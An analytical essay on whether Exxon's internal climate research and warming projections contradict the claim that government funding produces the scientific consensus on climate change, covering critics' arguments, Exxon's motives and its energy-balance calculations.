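# Exxon's internal climate projections as a test of the claim that funding drives scientific consensus

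## What does it mean to say that funding produces the climate consensus?

Between the late 1970s and the early 2000s, scientists at Exxon, the American oil company that became ExxonMobil in 1999, reported projections of how much the Earth would warm because of carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas. Although Exxon sold some of these fuels, most of the projections were close to those of scientists at universities and government laboratories, and to the warming that followed. AllSides' *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* (2023), a news report on the analysis behind this finding, adds that the company continued to cast doubt on climate science in public for years.

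Some critics have long argued that climate scientists agree with one another because their funders, mostly governments, reward the conclusion they share. Exxon looks like a counterexample to this funding claim, because it is an oil company that paid for the same kind of research and got the same answer. How good a counterexample it is depends on which version of the claim is being tested, since proponents have meant several different things by it.

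### What climate scientists agree on

The consensus is narrower than the public argument about it. Climate scientists agree that the Earth is warming and that human emissions are largely to blame. *What do sugar and climate change have in common?*, published by The Conversation, reports that about 97 per cent accept both points, with some variation between studies. The standard statement of their view comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that has reviewed the published research every few years since 1990. The IPCC's 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* gives a best estimate of 1.07°C for human-caused warming between the second half of the nineteenth century and the 2010s, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C. Scientists who agree on this can still disagree about how much more warming to expect, how much damage it will do and what governments should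 do about it.

Much of the disagreement over future warming is about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. *The Sixth Assessment Report of the IPCC* (Somerville, 2025) defines it as the warming expected at equilibrium, after the oceans, which are slow to take up heat, have adjusted to the change in the air. The air held about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide before industrialisation, so a doubling means about 560. The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Headline Statements* give a best estimate of 3°C. Some of the best-known proponents of the funding claim accept that people are warming the planet but argue for a much lower figure.

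### The claim in its authors' words

The blunt form of the claim is common in political journalism. Henry Payne of *National Review* wrote that money from government and left-wing foundations goes "only toward research that advances the warming regulatory agenda". The website Skeptical Science quotes this passage to rebut it in *Climate scientists would make more money in other careers*.

Richard Lindzen, an atmospheric physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a historical argument for the claim in *Climate Science* (2008). He argued that after the Second World War, American scientists believed the government supported them out of gratitude for radar, the atomic bomb and penicillin. By the end of the 1960s, they had come to think the real basis was fear, of the Soviet Union or of cancer, and later of harm to the environment. In his view, this shift replaced an incentive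 to solve problems with an incentive to keep them going. He thought climatology was especially vulnerable to this incentive because it was a small field that anyone could connect with natural disasters.

In 2013, Patrick Michaels, a climatologist at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, set out the mechanism step by step in Cato Unbound's *State-Funded Science*. He drew on public choice theory, the branch of economics that treats officials as pursuing their own interests. James Buchanan, one of the theory's founders, had exempted science, arguing that scientists share a commitment to truth, but Michaels thought this exemption was a mistake.

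Michaels argues that fields of research compete for a limited budget in Congress, so climate science has to look more urgent than, say, cancer research. It would not have received its $2 billion a year, he wrote, if people had not ranked global warming high among the nation's problems. He then imagines a congressional hearing at which a NASA administrator must say whether warming deserves another billion dollars. An administrator who called the issue exaggerated would soon lose the job. One who says yes then asks the department heads for programmes, and they ask their scientists for proposals. At each level, anyone who replies that climate change is not so important puts a career at risk.

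According to Michaels, only the federal government pays for enough research to let an academic publish the papers that tenure requires. The university also benefits, because it adds a surcharge to the grant, typically 50 per cent of salaries and benefits at a public university and up to about 70 per cent at a private one. Journals then send each paper for peer review by established researchers in the field, who owe their standing to the same grants. These reviewers have little reason to stop a paper that makes the problem look worse and, Michaels wrote, "every incentive to block one that concludes the opposite".

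Academic careers do depend on grants, and agencies do defend their budgets. But the hearing is imaginary, and a motive for calling climate change important is not a motive for reaching any particular result. An agency can ask for money because the answer is uncertain as easily as because it is bad, and declaring the science settled gives little reason to fund more of it. A defender of Michaels could reply that alarm keeps the money coming whether or not the science is settled. That may be so, but his account covers only American agencies. The IPCC's work involves more than 2,000 scientists from over 100 countries, according to *Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge* (Freudenburg and Muselli, 2010). The funding claim can explain agreement on that scale only if a great many governments, including some that depend on oil exports, reward the same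 conclusion.

### The count of 115 articles

Michaels did offer a test. He went through 13 months of *Science* and *Nature*, the two most prestigious general science journals, from 2006 and 2007, and found 115 items on climate change or its effects. By his own sorting, 83 reported that things were worse than earlier work had suggested and 9 that they were better. He set aside the other 23 as neutral or impossible to classify. (He later described the material, in an article for the Cato Institute, as every "article or story" on the subject, so the count may take in news items as well as research papers.)

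The original paper, Michaels (2008), *Evidence for “Publication Bias” concerning Global Warming in Science and Nature*, treats the 92 classified items as tosses of a coin. If existing forecasts are unbiased, the reasoning goes, a new finding is as likely to soften them as to worsen them. The chance that a fair coin gives a split at least as lopsided as 83 to 9, in either direction, is

P = 2 × [C(92,0) + C(92,1) + … + C(92,9)] / 2⁹² ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁶,

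where C(92,k) is the number of ways to get exactly k heads in 92 tosses. Michaels concluded that the literature was biased.

He had two grounds for expecting an even split. One was an analogy with weather forecasting, where each new model run is as likely to raise the forecast temperature for next Friday as to lower it. The other was a brief that a group of climate scientists had submitted to the US Supreme Court in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, in which they wrote that it was "just as possible" for damage to exceed their best predictions as for outcomes to be better. The Japan Times commentary *Addiction to the worst of worlds* (2008) also took 50-50 as the split that normal science should produce.

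The weather analogy is weaker than it looks. Forecasters get even odds because they compare their models with the actual weather every day and subtract any systematic error they find. Nobody can do that with a forecast for the year 2100. If the current estimate is too mild, honest corrections will mostly make it more severe, and the 2008 paper explicitly assumes there is no such error. There are known reasons why some estimates might have been too mild. For example, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues point out in *Climate change prediction* that no IPCC projection up to that time had counted the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release. Each study that fills such a gap adds to the number of "worse" findings, regardless of who funds it.

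Freudenburg and Muselli found almost the same pattern but drew the opposite conclusion. They collected 137 reports of new climate findings from four American newspapers that earlier research had found to overstate doubts about the consensus. Of these, 117 described findings worse than the consensus of the time, 15 roughly in line with it, and 5 less bad. They took this to suggest that the consensus had been too cautious, because industry and its allies attack alarming results harder than reassuring ones, which leads scientists to demand more evidence before accepting the alarming ones. A lopsided count cannot show whether the new findings overstate the problem or the old estimates understated it.

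Comparing projections with outcomes can help decide the question, and Brysse and colleagues reviewed several such comparisons. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science who co-wrote the review, later co-wrote the 2023 analysis of Exxon's projections, so she is a party to the wider dispute. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. Temperature rose by 0.33°C in the 16 years after 1990, in the upper part of the projected range. However, the IPCC's first report, in 1990, predicted more warming than followed. On this evidence, ice and sea level departed from projections more than temperature did. Michaels pooled findings about warming with findings about its effects, so his count is a poor guide to whether anyone had inflated climate sensitivity.

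The tosses are not independent either. If an assessment underestimates the melting of Greenland, ten later papers on Greenland will all count as "worse", though they correct a single error. Two famous journals are also an unrepresentative sample of a whole science. In *No evidence of publication bias in climate change science*, Harlos, Edgell and Hollander (2016) examined 1,154 experimental results on the response of marine life to climate change, from 120 articles in 31 journals, and found no sign that statistically non-significant results were missing. They did find that authors put their larger effects in the abstract and that the most prestigious journals published larger effects from smaller samples. The Cato Institute replied by stressing those last two findings, with some justification, because they do show a preference for dramatic results. But that preference alone would favour dramatic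 good news as much as dramatic bad news.

Michaels did not compare papers by source of funding. Even if the literature leaned as far as he inferred from the 83 and the 9, his test could not show whether the cause was grants, editors, or a run of real surprises.

### A definition and some totals

Michaels returned to the subject more cautiously two years after the Cato Unbound essay. In *Is the Government Buying Science or Support?*, Wojick and Michaels (2015) defined funding-induced bias as any scientific activity in which the prospect of money "influences the result in a way that benefits the funder". They listed fifteen practices in which it might occur, from the way an agency chooses its programmes and selects proposals to the adjustment of data and the writing of press releases. Bias might also grow at each stage, with one slanted budget leading to several slanted calls for proposals,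 each call to several projects, and each project to a number of papers and news stories. They made "no specific allegations" of federal bias. They wanted to start a line of research, since they had found a large literature on how companies bias the science they pay for and almost nothing on whether governments do.

Some of their suggestions are usable, such as comparing what the US climate programme spends on the carbon cycle with what it spends on the influence of the sun. Others would find bias too easily. Wojick and Michaels wrote that specific allegations may be the strongest evidence of bias, but people in political disputes also make unfounded allegations. The climatologist Judith Curry welcomed the paper and described the incentives as she had seen them. In *Is federal funding biasing climate research?*, she wrote that researchers at large state universities measure success in research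 dollars, programme managers by the size of their programmes, and agencies by their budgets. She made an exception for the most prestigious universities, where she said the regard of other scientists matters more.

The 2015 definition applies to any funder, though it was written with only one in mind. Under it, an oil company's funding biases its research when the result benefits the company. If the company's own scientists find that its main product will seriously warm the planet, that finding does not fit the definition.

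Other writers have based their argument on the amount of money involved. In 2009 the Australian science writer Joanne Nova compared the $79 billion that the US government had spent on climate-related work since 1989 with the $23 million that Exxon had given to sceptics, a ratio of more than 3,400 to one. The Capital Research Center, a conservative organisation that studies the funding of non-profit groups, later reported in *Climate Dollars* that federal spending on climate change from 1993 to 2014 came to more than $166 billion in 2012 dollars. *Climate Dollars* also discloses that Exxon had once donated to the centre.

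Totals like these show that the government had the means to influence the field. But they are a bad measure of how much money rewarded a particular finding, because Nova's $79 billion covered technology, foreign aid and tax breaks as well as science. The Capital Research Center itself raised the same objection against the sociologist Robert Brulle, who had added up the whole income of 91 conservative groups and so let readers suppose that all of it went on disputing climate change. Nova's $23 million also leaves out whatever Exxon spent on its own research.

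### Four versions of the claim

These texts contain at least four separate claims, which lead to different expectations about scientists on an oil company's payroll. Those expectations all depend on the company preferring to hear that warming is small, but Exxon also had other interests in the subject.

In the crudest version of the claim, scientists invent their results for money. Brysse and colleagues cite several politicians and writers who have called global warming a deception or a hoax. If this version were true, results would depend on who paid for them. An oil company's team would report little or no warming or, if its members were honest, would find that the published figures could not be reproduced. Lindzen comes close to this version when he writes that scientists change data that challenge the hypothesis, although he allows that many may sincerely believe their job is to vindicate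 the hypothesis.

Michaels accepts that the climate is warming but argues that the warming is exaggerated. In 2010 he told a congressional subcommittee that greenhouse warming was proceeding at a rate "clearly below the mean" of the IPCC's forecasts (*Testimony of Patrick J. Michaels to the Subcommittee on Energy and Environment*). If he is right, scientists without the incentive to exaggerate should find some warming but less of it, and an oil company's team should estimate a climate sensitivity well below that of its publicly funded colleagues. Measured temperatures should also, in time, fall short of the publicly funded projections, which can be checked without a second team.

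Funding can also steer which questions researchers study without changing their answers. An agency that pays for studies of the carbon cycle and neglects the sun will learn a lot about the carbon cycle, and all of it may be correct. Much of what Wojick and Michaels describe under agency programmes and calls for proposals is steering in this sense. If funding steers research this way, we would expect an oil company to study different questions from the government, perhaps natural causes of warming or how much carbon dioxide the oceans can absorb. But steering gives no reason to expect different answers when both study the same question, so a matching estimate of climate sensitivity is weak evidence against it.

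The remaining version, shared error, requires no dishonesty and little money. Wojick and Michaels open their paper with the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued that a field's basic beliefs (its "paradigm") direct what researchers look for and are hard to dislodge even when evidence turns against them. Scientists learn from the same teachers, use the same models and want the respect of the same colleagues, so they can all be wrong together. Grants may help sustain an established belief, but it could survive without them. An oil company that hires from the same university departments and borrows the same models will pick up the same mistake. If the consensus is a shared error, we should therefore expect the company's scientists to agree with everyone else, which we would not expect if it came from fabrication or exaggeration. Exposing the error takes a check from outside the group,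 such as the temperatures of later decades.

### The reply about pay

The usual answer to the funding claim is that climate science is a poor way to get rich. Skeptical Science collects the supporting figures. At Pennsylvania State University, whose geoscience department employed several well-known climate scientists, the average tenured professor earned about $120,000 a year in the early 2010s and a new recruit a little under $70,000. Oil and gas companies pay more. A large grant also doesn't give a scientist a large income. Scott Mandia, a college teacher, published the budget of a proposal to NASA for $437,232.67 over three years to train 135 schoolteachers. About $153,000 was for the participating teachers' costs, $76,000 for the institution's indirect costs and $204,000 for the labour of six investigators. The lead investigator's share was about $16,400 a year. The Conversation adds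 that a scientist who cared only about money would do better to take the contrarian side, where there is plenty of it.

This refutes the idea that climate scientists get rich from grants. But Michaels's argument was about who gets tenure and whose proposals win, and a scientist on a modest salary can depend on the next grant more than a rich one does. Mandia's budget also includes the item that Michaels and Lindzen complain about, $76,000 in indirect costs, which gives an institution a reason to want more grants. Scientists' salaries also have no bearing on whether they share an error. One reader made a similar objection in the comments on the Skeptical Science page, saying that the critics he met online rarely accused scientists of wanting to be rich and instead talked about groupthink and reviewers who protect the accepted theory.

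An article in The Conversation gives a better reply, which is that reviewers who award public grants have at most an intellectual commitment to a view, while a company that pays for research has a financial stake in the outcome. The article concedes that such commitments can bias reviewers too, and argues only that the effect is likely to be weaker. How much weaker is an empirical question that pay scales cannot settle. A more direct test would look at scientists paid by an organisation that stood to lose a great deal if warming turned out to be large.

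## Why did Exxon study climate change, and what did it hope to find?

An oil company's scientists are a good test of the funding claim only if the company preferred to hear that warming would be small. At the time, Exxon's managers and scientists wrote down several reasons for their research. Some suggest that preference, some suggest that the company needed to know the answer, and a few have more to do with government grants and public relations.

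### From a briefing to a proposal

In July 1977 James Black, a senior scientist at Exxon Research and Engineering, briefed Exxon's management committee, made up of the chairman, the president and the senior vice-presidents. He told them scientists broadly agreed that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way people were changing the climate. The following year he told a wider group of managers that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 2 to 3°C on average and by as much as 10°C at the poles. He also said people had perhaps five to ten years before hard decisions about energy might become critical. Inside Climate News, a non-profit news organisation, described both talks in a 2015 series that was a Pulitzer Prize finalist.

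Black took these figures from researchers outside the company, so Exxon's managers heard the unwelcome estimate before they paid for any research of their own and could have left further research to others.

In October 1977, Henry Shaw, another Exxon scientist, went to a meeting in Atlanta where scientists and Carter administration officials discussed carbon dioxide. He learned that the new Department of Energy planned to give research laboratories about $9 million to study it, which he saw as an opportunity. According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Believed Deep Dive Into Climate Research Would Protect Its Business*, the scientists in Atlanta thought two questions needed immediate study: how much of the extra carbon dioxide in the air came from cleared forests and how much from fossil fuels, and how quickly the oceans could absorb it.

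In March 1978 Harold Weinberg, one of Shaw's managers, proposed that Exxon start a worldwide research programme on carbon dioxide. Exxon Research decided that this was too much for any single institution, and that December Shaw wrote to its president, Edward David, to propose something smaller. David had been President Nixon's science adviser and already knew the subject. *Nixon Advisers’ Climate Research Plan* (Lavelle, 2024) reports that in 1971 his White House office drew up a plan for a global network of carbon dioxide monitoring stations, which the government never built.

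Shaw's letter, written on the letterhead of the laboratory director W. M. Cooper (1978), proposed three projects. Instruments on a tanker would measure carbon dioxide in the air and in surface seawater. Drilling ships, which stay in one place for weeks, would measure how fast the gas passes between air and sea in different weather. The third project would use about 100 bottles of French wine to help show where the extra carbon dioxide had come from.

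The wine project was meant to separate the carbon added to the air by fossil fuels from the carbon added by forest clearing. Grapes take their carbon from the air in the year they grow. Fossil fuels contain almost no carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, because it decayed long ago, so a fall in carbon-14 from one vintage to the next shows how much fossil carbon has entered the air. Another form, carbon-13, is scarcer in both fossil fuels and plants than in the air, so a fall in carbon-13 reflects both fossil fuels and forest clearing. Subtracting the fossil fuel share leaves the share from forests. Long (1981), in *Atmospheric CO2 Scoping Study*, an internal review of the programme, recorded that the project began in 1980. Garvey, Shaw's assistant, later testified that Exxon chose not to pursue it, and neither Long nor Garvey mentions a result.

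### What the Esso Atlantic measured

The tanker project was the only one of the three to get far. Edward Garvey had joined Exxon from college in 1978 to assist Shaw, and in August 1979 he oversaw the fitting of instruments to the *Esso Atlantic* at Aruba. Garvey's *Written Statement to the Congressional Oversight Committee* (2019) describes it as the fourth largest ship in the world. It sailed between the Gulf of Mexico and the Persian Gulf around southern Africa, crossing the equatorial Atlantic and the western Indian Ocean several times a year.

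In March 1979 Shaw, Garvey and their academic partners had explained the method to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a federal agency. Their slides, which Garvey attached to his testimony, treat the flow of carbon dioxide across the surface of the sea as a product of two quantities:

F = k × (p_sea − p_air).

Here p_sea and p_air are the pressures of carbon dioxide in the surface water and in the air just above it, and k is a transfer coefficient that depends on wind and waves. F is positive when the sea gives off carbon dioxide and negative when it absorbs it. The tanker measured the difference in pressure, along with temperature, salinity and acidity. The drilling ships would have supplied k, but Long's review shows that they had not started work by January 1981. Without a value of k from another source, even a full set of tanker data could not have shown how much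 carbon dioxide the oceans were absorbing.

Exxon had the ship but lacked the expertise, so it recruited Wallace Broecker and Taro Takahashi, two leading geochemists at Columbia University. Takahashi told Inside Climate News that he had set one condition, which Exxon accepted: "we shall publish our results to the open public no matter the results". Ray Weiss of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography joined later, and Exxon's engineers adapted one of his methods to build a gas analyser that could withstand use on an oil tanker.

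Garvey put the cost at over $900,000 a year at its peak. An Exxon budget memo of June 1982 lists the same sum for all the company's research on carbon dioxide, so his figure may cover more than the ship. The sum was a serious contribution to the science, since the federal government had spent $14 million on the carbon dioxide question in the 1980 financial year, though it was about 0.15 per cent of Exxon's research and development spending.

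The same memo ended the expansion. It immediately cut the 1982 budget from $900,000 to $385,000 and allowed only $150,000 for the following year, according to the archive Climate Files. The oil market had slumped and Exxon was laying off staff. Exxon stopped the tanker project so abruptly, Garvey testified, that the team had no time to process the measurements into final values. The project had produced one journal article, about the equipment. The researchers had looked at only part of the data, but they could see that equatorial waters held more carbon dioxide than temperate ones, as early carbon cycle models had predicted.

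There is little evidence that Exxon stopped because it disliked what it was finding. The lay-offs affected the whole company, nobody had yet worked out what the data implied for the oceans as a whole, and the Columbia scientists later used the measurements in their own papers. In one of these, from 2009, Takahashi's team concluded that the oceans absorb only about 20 per cent of the carbon dioxide that people emit each year. Exxon also kept paying for climate modelling, which was cheaper and which it had begun around 1980.

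### The documents and the company's denial

Almost none of this was public until 2015. That July, Inside Climate News' *Email Shows Exxon Was Studying Its Climate Impact in the ’80s* reported the recollections of Leonard Bernstein, a former employee. The outlet's main series began on 16 September, after reporters spent eight months interviewing former staff and searching archives, including Exxon's papers at the University of Texas. A team from the *Los Angeles Times* and Columbia's journalism school, working separately, reached similar conclusions.

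ExxonMobil replied that the reporters had cherry-picked their quotations. It posted many of the documents on its website and invited people to read them all. Supran and Oreskes (2017) did so for *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, but could assemble only 32 internal documents, dating from 1977 to 1995. That is a small sample of the paperwork of one of the world's largest companies, and journalists had chosen most of it. If no surviving memo records a manager asking for a lower estimate of warming, that is only weak evidence that no manager did.

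The company also disputed the tanker's purpose. Its spokesman, Richard Keil, said that the project aimed to improve understanding of the marine carbon cycle and "had nothing to do with CO2 emissions". The first claim is fair, but Exxon's own papers rule out the second, which would make the tanker irrelevant to the company's motives. Exxon studied the marine carbon cycle to find out where the emissions went. The slides for NOAA are titled "Proposed Exxon research program to help assess the greenhouse effect". In July 1979 Shaw told Weinberg that the tanker would "provide information on the possible growth of CO2 in the atmosphere". Exxon's *Technological Forecast on CO2 Greenhouse Effect* (1980) lists measuring the oceans' role as the ultimate sink for carbon dioxide among the project's main objectives.

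### What a reassuring answer would have been worth

Each question Exxon chose had a possible answer that would have suited the company. If the deep ocean was absorbing carbon dioxide quickly, the industry would have more time before anyone restricted its products. If cleared forests had caused much of the increase in atmospheric carbon dioxide, the industry would bear less of the blame. Exxon's choice of questions could therefore look like a case of funding steering research.

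According to Long's review, Exxon picked the two questions partly because the government had given both high priority, and partly because the company thought it could offer something unusual, a supertanker, which few laboratories owned. The link between the questions and the industry's interests comes mostly from Inside Climate News. It is a reasonable inference, but the reporters did not quote any Exxon scientist who hoped to find that the oceans absorb a large share of carbon dioxide.

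One executive does seem to have favoured the more comfortable view. In June 1980 Weinberg, a research manager, correctly told a company meeting that in some regions, where deep water rises to the surface, the sea gives off more carbon dioxide than it absorbs. George Piercy, a senior vice-president and board member, questioned him closely and argued that the oceans could hold higher concentrations, according to Climate Files' summary of a memo.

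In *Research in Atmospheric Science*, a November 1979 memo to Weinberg, Shaw urged Exxon to start "a very aggressive defensive program" in atmospheric science and climate, because laws affecting its business would probably pass. He explains what he means with two examples from other industries. Critics of Exxon quote this phrase most readily, and out of context it sounds like a plan to gather material to fight those laws.

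Shaw wrote that aircraft makers had been unprepared when critics said supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer. Scientists had since come to think the fear was mistaken, and a better-prepared industry could have produced the data to show it. Chemical companies had been just as unprepared for the charge that Freon, the gas in aerosol cans, was destroying ozone. That charge seemed to be correct, and a company that saw it coming could have developed a substitute and withdrawn the product before the government stepped in. Exxon could not know which example it resembled without accurate research. Shaw said he wanted to influence legislation, but he also thought it was in Exxon's interest for the laws to be based on "hard scientific data".

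Exxon's interests are easier to see in what it concluded from the science. In a May 1981 draft statement of its position (Exxon 1981), the company accepted that a doubling of carbon dioxide would raise the average temperature by 3°C, but said that there was "sufficient time to study the problem" and no reason to hold back synthetic fuels (liquid fuels from coal or oil shale). This argument depended on when the doubling would occur. The 1980 forecast had put it at about 2060. The 1981 statement put it about 100 years away, on the grounds that high prices and energy conservation had slowed the growth of fossil fuel use. By 1984 Exxon's date was 2090, later than the dates given by the three outside bodies Shaw used for comparison. Prices had risen, so the revisions may have been honest. But a later date was convenient for an oil company, and it did not change the estimate of climate sensitivity.

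### Why Exxon needed accurate research

Shaw's 1978 letter is the best evidence that the company wanted the truth. He wrote that Exxon needed a team of scientists to evaluate the research critically and "be able to carry bad news, if any, to the corporation". He added that the team would have to earn the respect of other scientists, the government and Exxon's own managers by tackling a major uncertainty and supplying the missing data.

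Shaw was asking for money when he wrote this, and he also promised that the programme would have great public relations value. But he was writing to research executives, and he evidently expected the offer of bad news to appeal to them. The same reason appears in the slides for NOAA and in Long's 1981 review, alongside the aim of giving the government good information so that it would not make bad policy.

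Garvey testified that Shaw told him Exxon was doing the research to earn "a place at the table" when scientists and policymakers discussed climate change. Garvey had been a junior engineer and was recalling a supervisor's words after forty years, and he said only that it was his understanding that the board had approved the project. But the letter and the slides support his account of the motive.

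Even if Exxon wanted a say in the climate debate for selfish reasons, it needed sound research to get one. Outside experts would have noticed if its measurements always favoured oil, and would then have given its opinion little weight. This would explain why Exxon agreed to Takahashi's condition. Promising two independent scientists that they could publish whatever they found would have been foolish for a company that wanted only good news. The promise applied to the academics on the tanker project, not to everything Exxon wrote. In 1982 the company's environmental affairs office circulated a long primer on the greenhouse effect to managers and marked it as not for distribution outside Exxon.

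Exxon also had investments to plan. In 1980 it signed a contract to develop the Natuna gas field off Indonesia, which held about 46 trillion cubic feet of usable gas and 154 trillion of other gases, mostly carbon dioxide. An early internal estimate put the project's emissions no higher than those from burning an equivalent amount of coal. In February 1981 the project's manager, Gilbert Gervasi, redid the calculation and found that they would be almost twice as high. Former employees told the reporters that directors came to insist that the project could not go ahead unless Exxon dealt with the carbon dioxide. Bernstein recalled that the company needed to understand whether concern about the climate would lead to regulation. An underestimate of warming would not have helped Exxon decide whether to spend billions of dollars on such a field.

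### Federal money and other fuels

According to Michaels, federal grants reward scientists who make climate change look serious. Exxon's scientists hoped for federal money too. Part of Shaw's job in the mid-1970s was to find projects that could attract it. The three projects in his letter would cost $8 million in total, and he expected the Department of Energy to pay for the tanker work after the first year. Garvey testified that Exxon also wanted the government to recognise the importance of its research. NOAA's scientists heard the presentation, but the government chose not to take part. In January 1981 a proposal for joint sponsorship was still pending with the Department of Energy. Inside Climate News reports that Exxon's enthusiasm faded when the money did not arrive.

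This weakens the contrast between Exxon and a university department, at least until 1981. A defender of the funding claim can say that Exxon's team had been writing proposals for the same officials as everyone else. But while the hope of a grant gave Shaw a reason to describe carbon dioxide as important, the grant would have paid for measurements of the sea, and nothing in the proposal made the money depend on the results. Exxon eventually paid for the work itself.

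Exxon was also not sure it would remain an oil company. In the 1970s it considered gradually becoming a general energy business, and a company that could sell solar cells would have less to fear from bad news about oil. One of its scientists had found a way to cut the cost of solar cells by 80 per cent, and its chairman, Clifton Garvin, let it be known that he heated his swimming pool with solar power. David wrote to Piercy in November 1979 that the greenhouse research might change how the company viewed coal and synthetic fuels relative to nuclear and solar energy.

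But Exxon's biggest hopes were for synthetic fuels, which would have made the problem worse. Its researchers estimated that producing and burning shale oil would release 1.4 to 3 times as much carbon dioxide as ordinary oil. In 1981 Randall Meyer, a senior vice-president, called for a national programme that would cost almost $800 billion over three decades, and he did not mention carbon dioxide in a 21-page speech. In the extract of his letter on Climate Files' *1979 Exxon memo from Edward David Jr. to Exxon SVP George Piercy*, David noted that people were already using the greenhouse effect as an argument against these fuels. Diversification gave Exxon a possible way out of oil, but its preference for synthetic fuels gave it more to lose from concern about the greenhouse effect.

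### How the motive changed

In 1977 and 1978, Exxon had only a mild incentive to find that carbon dioxide was not a problem. It had a great deal at stake in the long run, but it expected no measurable warming until about 2000, and Shaw was at least as interested in winning federal support as in protecting oil. Exxon still did not treat the matter as urgent in 1979. Climate Files' *1979 Exxon Memo about API's CO2 Effects Paper* shows the company advising that carbon dioxide should not be a high priority for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association.

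A reassuring result would have been most useful to Exxon between late 1979 and 1981, when the company was campaigning for synthetic fuels, its opponents were citing carbon dioxide as an argument against these fuels, and Shaw expected legislation. During the same period, Exxon installed the instruments on the tanker under an agreement that let the Columbia scientists publish whatever they found.

From 1982 until about 1988 Exxon still stood to lose from a large estimate of warming, but the pressure had eased. Long's review had found no near-term threat of laws to control carbon dioxide, the synthetic fuels programme was collapsing along with the price of oil, and federal money for the tanker was no longer likely. In the 1982 budget memo, Alvin Natkin of Exxon's science and technology department wrote that the remaining funds would maintain in-house expertise. Exxon's scientists published most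 of their early modelling papers in this period. No known document shows a manager pressing them for a low estimate, and the company had practical uses for a correct one. In 1982 Roger Cohen, who headed the laboratory for theoretical sciences, warned that the results might attract press attention because of Exxon's business, but he also argued that the company had an ethical duty to let its scientists publish, and it let them.

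Exxon gained a strong motive to dispute global warming at the end of the 1980s, when governments began to discuss limits on emissions and the company began publicly casting doubt on the science. Exxon feared that a growing consensus would lead to expensive policies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Exxon went from leader*. Even so, Duane LeVine, its manager of science and strategy development, told the board in 1989 that scientists generally agreed that greenhouse gases could warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C by the middle of the 21st century. Cohen had reported the same range in 1982 as the consensus for a doubling of carbon dioxide.

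## How did Exxon's scientists calculate future warming, and whose models were they?

The range of 1.5 to 4.5°C that Cohen and LeVine gave their superiors came from scientists outside Exxon. Documents that report this range show little more than that Exxon's managers knew what other scientists thought. But Exxon's staff also made their own projections, working out some parts themselves and borrowing others. Whether they checked the consensus or adopted it depends on which parts were their own.

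### From fuel to temperature

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), found 16 projections of global temperature in the company's internal documents and scientific papers from 1977 to 2003. They classify all the underlying models as types of energy balance model. Such a model tracks the energy reaching the planet from the sun, the energy leaving it as infrared radiation, and the heat the oceans absorb, but it does not simulate weather. General circulation models, which divide the atmosphere into a grid and calculate winds, clouds and rain in each cell, need far more computing power. They largely replaced the simpler models in the late 1980s.

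The easiest projection to follow is in the primer on the greenhouse effect that Exxon's planning staff wrote in April 1982. Marvin Glaser, the manager of environmental affairs programmes, sent it out that November and told his colleagues in *CO2 "Greenhouse" Effect* (Glaser, 1982) that they could draw on it when discussing the subject with outsiders. The primer's full text is an exhibit to the *Affidavit of Justin Anderson*, which a lawyer for ExxonMobil signed in 2020 to defend the company against a lawsuit by the state of Massachusetts.

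The planners began with Exxon's own long-range forecast of energy demand. In the version they used, world coal consumption more than quadruples between 1979 and 2050, while oil peaks around 2030. They then multiplied the energy from each fuel by the carbon it releases per quad (a quadrillion British thermal units), which is 21.0 million tonnes for oil, 14.2 million for natural gas and 25.6 million for coal. The 138 quads of oil that the world burned in 1979 therefore come to 2.9 billion tonnes of carbon. Total fossil fuel emissions rise from 5.6 billion tonnes of carbon in 1979 to 14.5 billion in 2050.

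Only part of this carbon stays in the air. The planners put the share at 53.5 per cent by comparing the past increase in the air with past emissions from fuel. This let them avoid estimating how much carbon came from cleared forests, which the wine project was supposed to help determine. The ratio would hold as long as forest clearing kept pace with fuel use. They expected people to emit 69.3 billion tonnes between 1979 and 1990, of which 37.1 billion would stay in the air and raise the concentration of carbon dioxide from 337 to 355 parts per million.

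Exxon had made a similar calculation in the summer of 1979, when an intern, Steve Knisely, projected that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach about 400 parts per million by 2010. He also calculated that the industry might have to leave 80 per cent of its recoverable reserves in the ground to keep that concentration from doubling. Anderson objects that Massachusetts quoted the study without disclosing that an intern wrote it. That is a reasonable complaint about how much authority the study had inside Exxon, but it does not affect the arithmetic.

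The next step is to turn carbon dioxide into heat. The more of the gas there is in the air, the less infrared radiation escapes to space. Radiative forcing is the size of this change, in watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface. When a document gave only concentrations, Supran and colleagues estimated the forcing with a standard formula:

ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀),

where C₀ is the concentration at the start and C the concentration later. Because of the logarithm, every doubling adds the same amount, about 3.7 watts per square metre, whether the air goes from 280 to 560 parts per million or from 560 to 1,120.

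The planet then warms until it sends enough extra heat into space to cancel the forcing. Climate sensitivity, S, is the warming this takes for one doubling, so for any other change the eventual warming is

T = S × ΔF / 3.7 = S × log₂(C / C₀).

The oceans delay this warming, because they have to heat up too. In the simplest energy balance model,

H × dT/dt = ΔF − (3.7 / S) × T,

where T is now the warming so far and H is the heat needed to warm the water under each square metre of surface by 1°C. The right-hand side is the forcing minus the extra heat that the warmer planet already loses to space. What remains goes into the water.

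In most general circulation models of the time, the ocean had a surface layer about 70 metres deep, and almost no heat passed below it. According to the equation, if the climate sensitivity, S, is 3°C, such a layer gets almost two-thirds of the way to its eventual temperature in the seven or eight years after a sudden rise in carbon dioxide. The delay is longer if S is higher or if heat also leaks into deeper water.

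### The projection in the 1982 briefing

Suppose carbon dioxide rises from 450 to 600 parts per million. The forcing is 5.35 × ln(600/450), or about 1.54 watts per square metre. With a sensitivity of 3°C, the eventual warming is

3 × log₂(600/450) ≈ 1.25°C.

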